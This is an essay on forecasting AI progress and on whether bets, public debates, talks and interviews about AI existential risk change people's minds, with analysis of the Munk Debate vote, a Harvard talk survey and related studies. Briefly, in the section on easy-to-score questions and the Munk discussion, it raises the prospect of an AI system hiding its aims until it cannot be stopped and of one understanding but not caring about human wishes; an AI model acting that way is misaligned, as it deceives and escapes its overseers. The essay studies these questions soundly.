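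The largest errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

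Todd identifies two mistakes behind his early forecasts. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, in case the faster pace didn't last. He also treated going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark more like going from 10% to 12%, but when scores are low, it takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and he says his forecasts became more accurate.

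This is the most convincing example here of someone learning from a failed forecast, because Todd can name his errors and they apply to other questions. If he had only written "progress will be rapid", he would have had nothing to correct. But he was already on the concerned side, and the lesson made him expect AI even sooner, so his views became more accurate but, if anything, moved further from the sceptics'.

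Not all the scores favour people who expected a great deal from AI. Todd and most other forecasters predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth, and they were right. Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted the same, on the grounds that organisations change slowly. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may also turn out too high.

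*AI 2027* had erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to roughly 75%. Scores like these ought to bring the sides closer, since one side had expected too little progress and the other too much.

But their 65% depends on how they averaged the predictions. Grouping them into categories gave a pace between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and the median prediction gave 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo explained why they preferred the lower figures, which were also less flattering. Another scorer could have reported a higher figure from the same data.

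Some of Todd's forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, through which the Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Researchers could use such a panel to test whether the people who miss by the most also revise the most, which they can't do with a single tournament. They would also need to ask repeatedly about long-run risk, because people can get better at forecasting benchmarks without changing their view of the danger. Todd compares the panel's forecasts with outcomes but tracks only his own revisions.

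### Questions that are easy to score

Most of the questions that resolve quickly are about test scores, prices and dates. Vera fears that a capable system will hide its aims until nobody can stop it, and no benchmark can settle whether that will happen. Tomas could lose every bet on mathematics and still consistently say that a machine that proves theorems has no wish to rule anybody. A long run of such bets could mislead readers into thinking that the side with the better record on benchmarks is also right about extinction.

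Christiano answered that the two sides need many bets, since each one shifts the odds only a little. The eight-week study looked for the questions that would matter most, but even the best closed only about a twentieth of the gap. Karger and colleagues suggest scoring things besides outcomes, such as which questions forecasters find most informative and which explanations help them. That makes more of the debate measurable, but the added measures rely on people's opinions.

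Policy makes the problem harder because it depends on conditional questions. Suppose Vera says the risk is 10% if governments pause AI development and 20% if they don't. Only one of those things will happen, so nobody will see the outcome of the other. Alexander calls conditional forecasts one of the main remaining challenges for AI forecasters, which have become good at ordinary ones. If somebody solved this, Vera and Tomas could use a cheap and fairly neutral AI forecaster on more of the claims that divide them, provided they both agreed to trust it.

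Making a question precise can also take more effort than it seems worth. One of Sentinel's readers asked for a stricter definition of superhuman AI, saying their median could be anything from a few years to a few centuries depending on the definition. The reply was that a periodical like Sentinel's needn't worry much about the exact wording. That is reasonable for a weekly bulletin, but readers can't tell how much of the twenty-year spread among its forecasters comes from different definitions.

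### Paying people to predict each other

The tournament rewarded people for predicting other people's forecasts. If everyone has the same evidence and expects the others to report their best estimates, your best guess at their answer is your own best estimate. People then have a reason to think hard about 2100, even though the outcome will come too late to reward them for being right. In an earlier experiment by Karger, Tetlock and others, people rewarded this way forecast about as accurately as people rewarded for being right.

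The argument fails for someone who thinks everyone else is mistaken. If Vera believes the risk is 20% but expects the group's median to be 3%, she earns most by writing 3%. The tournament dealt with this by separately asking for her own forecast, so she could give both numbers, but it didn't reward her for getting the 20% right.

Participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts also gave lower estimates of the probability of catastrophe and extinction. Perhaps people with good judgement see less danger. Or perhaps people with ordinary opinions find it easier to guess what others think, while those with alarming opinions overestimate how many people share them. We can't tell from the tournament which explanation is right, so the correlation gives Tomas only limited support.

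### Collecting on the end of the world

Someone who bets that humanity will go extinct can't collect the winnings. Christiano suggested betting on fast economic growth instead, and said Yudkowsky would win once the world seemed too close to ending for four more years of progress. Christiano admitted that this was unsatisfying, since Yudkowsky would be paid just before the money became useless. Long-term bets on harmless outcomes also tie up money for years. One trader thought the Olympiad market was badly mispriced but saw that betting to correct it would tie up the stake until 2025.

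Another solution is to pay the worried person first. In 2017 Bryan Caplan, the economist who proposed the ideological Turing test, gave Yudkowsky $100. If AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation. Michael Vassar, who took the other side of the wager in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, asked his opponent how winning such bets could get people to update their beliefs. Caplan's bet has the same problem, because Yudkowsky could pay him in 2030 without either man changing his mind.

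The bet is also weaker evidence of what they believed than it appears. Repaying double after thirteen years amounts to borrowing at about 5.5% a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky could otherwise have borrowed at 3%, he would have owed about $147 on each $100, so Caplan's terms were attractive to him only if he put the chance of doom by 2030 above 27%. If his alternative was 5.5%, any chance above zero would have made the terms attractive, and at zero interest the chance would have had to be above 50%. Yudkowsky also joked that he wanted Caplan's remarkable record of winning bets to help the world survive.

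## Do public debates and talks about AI risk change their audiences' minds?

Caplan and Yudkowsky needed no audience for their bet, but a public debate is mostly for the audience. A speaker who doesn't sway the opponent at all can still sway hundreds of listeners. To persuade Tomas, Vera has to find out what his 1% depends on. If she only wants to persuade the audience, she can ignore his cruxes and say whatever the listeners find convincing.

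In 2026 Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has argued that AI might not be so dangerous, to a public debate. Pinker replied with an open letter instead, because he thought in-person debates were confrontational and didn't seek the truth. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed, but said he hadn't proposed the debate to find the truth. He joked that it was a substitute for a duel, because he considered Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable.

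### The Munk Debate

Organisers often measure a debate's effect by having the audience vote before and after it. The best-known such vote on AI risk took place on 22 June 2023 at the Munk Debates, a Toronto-based series. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Yann LeCun, and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for it. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogical reasoning at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it. Each speaker gave a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of open discussion and then closing statements.

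Before the debate 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they were prepared to change their minds. Von Wendt (2023) recounts in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that the voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked for the second vote by email. The first figures were 61% for and 39% against, which the organisers later changed to 64% and 36%. They have not said how many people answered.

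Munk Debates' results page, *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), gives a three-point swing and names LeCun and Mitchell the winners, although nearly two-thirds of voters still rejected their position. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* puts their gain at four points. Rounding could explain the difference, since a fall from 67.4% to 63.6% is 3.8 points, which rounds to four, but becomes three if both percentages are rounded first.

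The yes vote at the Munk debate fell from 67% to 64%, so at least 3% of voters switched sides. A notice from Munk Debates (2023) said that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinion, but the share could have been much higher. The totals would be the same if 36% of voters had gone from yes to no and 33% from no to yes, the most that could have switched.

Several other stories would produce the same totals, or nearly:

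- One voter in ten on each side switches, perhaps because they were unsure and picked almost at random. The yes side loses 6.7 points, gains 3.3 and ends at 63.6%.
- Nobody changes their mind, but 50% of the yes voters answer the email and 57% of the no voters do.
- Nobody changes their mind, but three people in every hundred are sceptics who voted yes at first, to make their side's gain look bigger. Nothing suggests that this happened in Toronto, but a rule that rewards the larger swing invites it.

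The first of these is a general problem for any motion that starts out popular. If a share *s* of each side switches, a majority of *p* becomes

$$p' = p - s\,(2p-1)$$

so the larger side always shrinks, whatever anybody said on the stage. A lead of two to one gives the minority twice as many people to win over.

Allowing people to vote "undecided" creates a different difficulty, because a side can gain votes without anyone switching sides. Vice's *How to Turn People Cynical About Artificial Intelligence* describes an earlier debate on the motion "Don't Trust The Promises of Artificial Intelligence", which opened with 30% for, 41% against and 29% undecided. People watching online could also vote. If the undecided had split 20 to 9 in favour, the motion would have ended on 50% without anyone switching sides. The reporter did switch, having started the evening confident that she knew enough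 to vote against the motion.

An organiser could easily add a control group. Half the ticket-holders, picked at random, would vote a second time just before the debate begins, and the other half would do so just after it ends.

Even a reliable vote on this motion would have been a poor measure of how likely listeners thought a catastrophe was, because the motion doesn't specify how likely one must be to count as a threat. A listener whose estimate fell from 60% to 20% would probably vote yes both times. Another, whose estimate stayed at 2%, could vote yes at first because 2% is alarming, then no because Mitchell had made the word "threat" sound hysterical.

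### What LeCun and Bengio disagreed about

According to von Wendt, LeCun granted that the technology could go wrong but said that people can and will prevent it, because nobody would build a superintelligent machine that wasn't safe. Bengio and Tegmark replied that people must take the threat seriously to prevent it.

These positions are closer than they sound. Ask whether the sea threatens Amsterdam, and a visitor who trusts the dykes will say no, while the engineer who maintains them will say yes. Both may expect the streets to stay dry. Chalmers's method of elimination, which bars the disputed word, leaves two sentences:

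1. Advanced AI could destroy humanity if nobody worked to make it safe.
2. Developers will do that work well enough and soon enough.

LeCun could accept the first, but his case rested on the second, which Bengio and Tegmark doubted. The useful question for him was therefore how he would build a machine as capable as a person that stays docile, and why he expected everyone else to build theirs that way. Because they argued over whether there "is" a threat, he could answer by saying he trusted engineers in general.

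Mitchell voted no for a different reason than LeCun. She thought AI would stay well below human level for the foreseeable future, and called the fears ungrounded speculation. A listener who moved to "no" might therefore have come to believe either that human-level AI is not a realistic prospect or that it is coming and will be obedient, and the vote count combines both groups.

Mitchell also argued that a superintelligent machine would be too clever to misunderstand what people want. No one on stage replied that such a machine would understand people's wishes perfectly well but not care about them, so the audience could not weigh that argument. One of von Wendt's readers thought the other side had missed a chance to make it. MIRI's researchers had drawn the same distinction between understanding and caring in their argument with Barnett.

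Listeners with firm views mostly thought their own side won. Von Wendt, who counted himself among the 8% unwilling to change their minds, thought LeCun and Mitchell had far weaker arguments. The commentators in the podcast *Munk Debate on AI* strongly agreed with Mitchell and complained that Bengio relied on speculation about future technology. Although von Wendt had paid close attention and was on Bengio's side, he wrongly recorded "10 to 50%" as Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe. Bengio replied in the comments that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

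Another reader moved in the opposite direction from the vote. He agreed with LeCun and Mitchell but ended the debate slightly closer to Bengio, mainly because his own side had made only points he already knew. If many listeners are like him, a debate can move each camp a little towards the other, and these shifts will largely cancel out in the overall vote.

### Later debates, mostly without votes

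Public debates on AI risk have become common since then, but no before-and-after vote on one from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been published. In November 2025, Tegmark debated a ban on superintelligence with Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation. Liron Shapira put the event online as *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball Debate*. At a conference in Berkeley in June 2026, Shapira hosted a debate in which he argued with a series of opponents about whether AI will destroy humanity. The audience voted only on when the next opponent should step in, according to Shapira's *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity*, so the votes didn't measure what people believed about the risk.

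### An evening at Harvard

The most detailed measurement comes from a talk that Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares also co-authored the study of the talk, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which reports how the audience's opinions changed.

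Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected objections from colleagues and from people in AI safety. He asked, for instance, whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing and may grasp human goals better. The audience heard these counterarguments as questions from a host, since Soares had no opponent.

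The survey asked for the probability that future AI will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven bands, such as 40–60%. About 180 people attended, of whom 129 answered before the event and 113 after. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people, and based their main results on those. Both counts therefore cover the same people, which avoids one of the worst faults of the Munk vote.

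Of the 89, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 stayed in the same band. This table divides them by how much they said they had previously heard about the arguments. (One person who had heard nothing appears only in the last row.)

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised | Unchanged | Lowered | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
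| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 points |

The study's summary leads with the median, which rose from 50% to 70%. The mean, which rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, is a better guide to the size of the effect, because the median could only stay the same or move to the middle of another band.

Nine of the 15 people who knew a little changed their answer, and all nine raised it. If raising and lowering were equally likely, that would happen once in 512 tries. Only two experts changed their answer, and both lowered it, which would happen once in four tries, so the study gives almost no reason to think that such talks reassure experts. It gives good reason to think that the talks rarely alarm experts further, though this is tentative because there were only ten experts.

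The newcomers' answers shifted, but the survey can't show how much of the shift came from Soares's arguments and how much from a wish to please him. The answers were anonymous, which helps, but people saw the same question again just after spending an hour with an author who was likeable, or whom they had at least chosen to hear. Another weakness is that Kestin and Soares asked the familiarity question only afterwards. Someone shaken by the talk might decide in retrospect that they had known only "a little", while someone who had heard nothing new might call themselves well read. That alone would produce part of the pattern in the table.

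The audience was also far from typical. Its median before the talk was 50%, while AI researchers gave 5% in a 2023 survey with a similar question. The comparison is rough, because AI had advanced a great deal between the survey and the talk, and the researchers weren't told to assume that nobody intervenes. That assumption matters for the 70% too, since someone who expects governments to step in could consistently give 70% here and 10% as their P(doom). The question also includes disempowerment, so it covers the future that Greenblatt complained the eight-week study had left out.

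Agreement that AI extinction risk should be a global priority was already at 93%, which left little room to grow, and it rose to 96%. The share who agreed strongly rose more, from 73% to 85%.

The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%. Confidence rose most among those who had known a little beforehand, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. Kestin and Soares think this supports the view that people had really changed their minds, because those who raised their estimates tended to become more confident as well. The same pattern would appear if people had heard one case put well and didn't yet know what its critics say. After an hour on a subject this disputed, a newcomer might reasonably have been more worried but less certain.

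Before the talk, audience members gave similar estimates whether or not they knew the subject well. The talk shifted the audience's views, and afterwards those less familiar with the subject were more worried than those who knew it well.

### Experts who read a warning

Field is the only one of these researchers who used a control group. The readings that he assigned to his AI experts at random each took less than five minutes:

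- Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, on why machines may end up with the wrong goals.
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning that is mostly about other technologies.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a dramatic account of the near future.
- A *WIRED* article about a way to block malicious uses of AI, as the control.

Afterwards, agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated fell slightly, and agreement that researchers should be concerned about them rose slightly. Neither change was large enough to rule out chance, and the warnings did no better than the *WIRED* article. Readers found Russell's piece the most convincing. Some were scathing about what they had read. One wrote that it offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

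Field takes this as a sign that experts hold robust world views and may be defensive about them. The experiment is too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, and groups of that size could easily fail to reveal a real shift of half a point on a five-point scale. The rise in confidence at Harvard was only 0.3, though it was clear when 89 people were compared with their own earlier answers. Field's results do make it unlikely that a few pages by a respected author would win over many sceptical experts.

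### Interviews with AI researchers

In 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, tried a longer and more personal approach, interviewing 97 AI researchers about the future of AI. Gates presented the standard arguments for existential risk and asked the researchers what they thought. Unlike the audience at a talk, they could raise their own objections and get answers.

Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of them, and 82 replied, an unusually high response rate. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. None of that 15% had said during the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment. This is the only one of these studies that looked for effects after the day of the event.

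The question about beliefs allowed only yes or no, so a researcher who came away thinking the danger was real would say yes, as would one who came away thinking the arguments were worse than expected. There was no control group, and people who have had a pleasant conversation may exaggerate its influence when the other person writes to ask. Gates also told a reader that few researchers had accepted the original invitation, which "biased the sample towards... friendly" people. However, the invitation didn't mention AI safety, so the subject wasn't the participants' reason for accepting.

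### Did the listeners hear both sides?

Gates's results hint that the interviews had a more lasting effect on people who were new to AI safety, though the post describes this as uncertain. That fits the pattern at Harvard and the eight-week study, in which committed experts barely changed their views.

Newcomers have good reason to move further. Someone who has heard only three arguments learns a lot from hearing five more, and should update more than a sceptic who has spent 80 hours on the subject and recognises all five. But newcomers are also the least able to notice what a speaker has left out, so the same 15 people at Harvard might have moved 12 points down if Mitchell had addressed them instead.

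With only one speaker, Kestin and Soares couldn't tell whether people combine what they hear from different speakers or move towards whoever spoke last. Researchers could test this by having half the newcomers hear Soares first and Mitchell a week later, and the other half hear them in the opposite order. If both halves finish at about the same estimate, people are combining what they heard. If each half finishes close to the last speaker's estimate, the Harvard result mostly reflects who was speaking. The researchers should also ask people to write down the best arguments on each side, as the organisers of the eight-week study did. Neither the Munk voters nor the Harvard audience had to explain the view they had rejected.

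Audiences can also change their minds without learning anything new. The journalist Paul Wells had been reading distractedly about the dangers of AI before Paul Christiano lectured in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, writes that the week's talks made the risk "feel more real and urgent". This may have corrected his view if he had been failing to take in what he read, but a gifted speaker could also make a false claim feel more real and urgent.

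In Boeree's *Anti-Debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI Policy*, Kokotajlo and Ball first held an ordinary debate on whether governments should regulate advanced AI or leave it to companies and the market. Each then had to steelman the other's view, criticise his own arguments and look for a solution that combined both views. Each could object if the other misstated his view, which removes Bensinger's main complaint about steelmanning. Boeree calls the format experimental. She asked viewers whom they found more compelling, but she gives no figures on what they believed or understood before and after the event.

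A simpler alternative is to let people hear each side separately and at length. The Hub (2023) published interviews with all four Munk debaters that the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, recorded before the debate. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, AI judges chose the right answer more often after reading two separate arguments than after reading a debate. People may respond differently from AI judges. The Munk audience would have been a good group to test, with half listening to the interviews instead of attending the debate.
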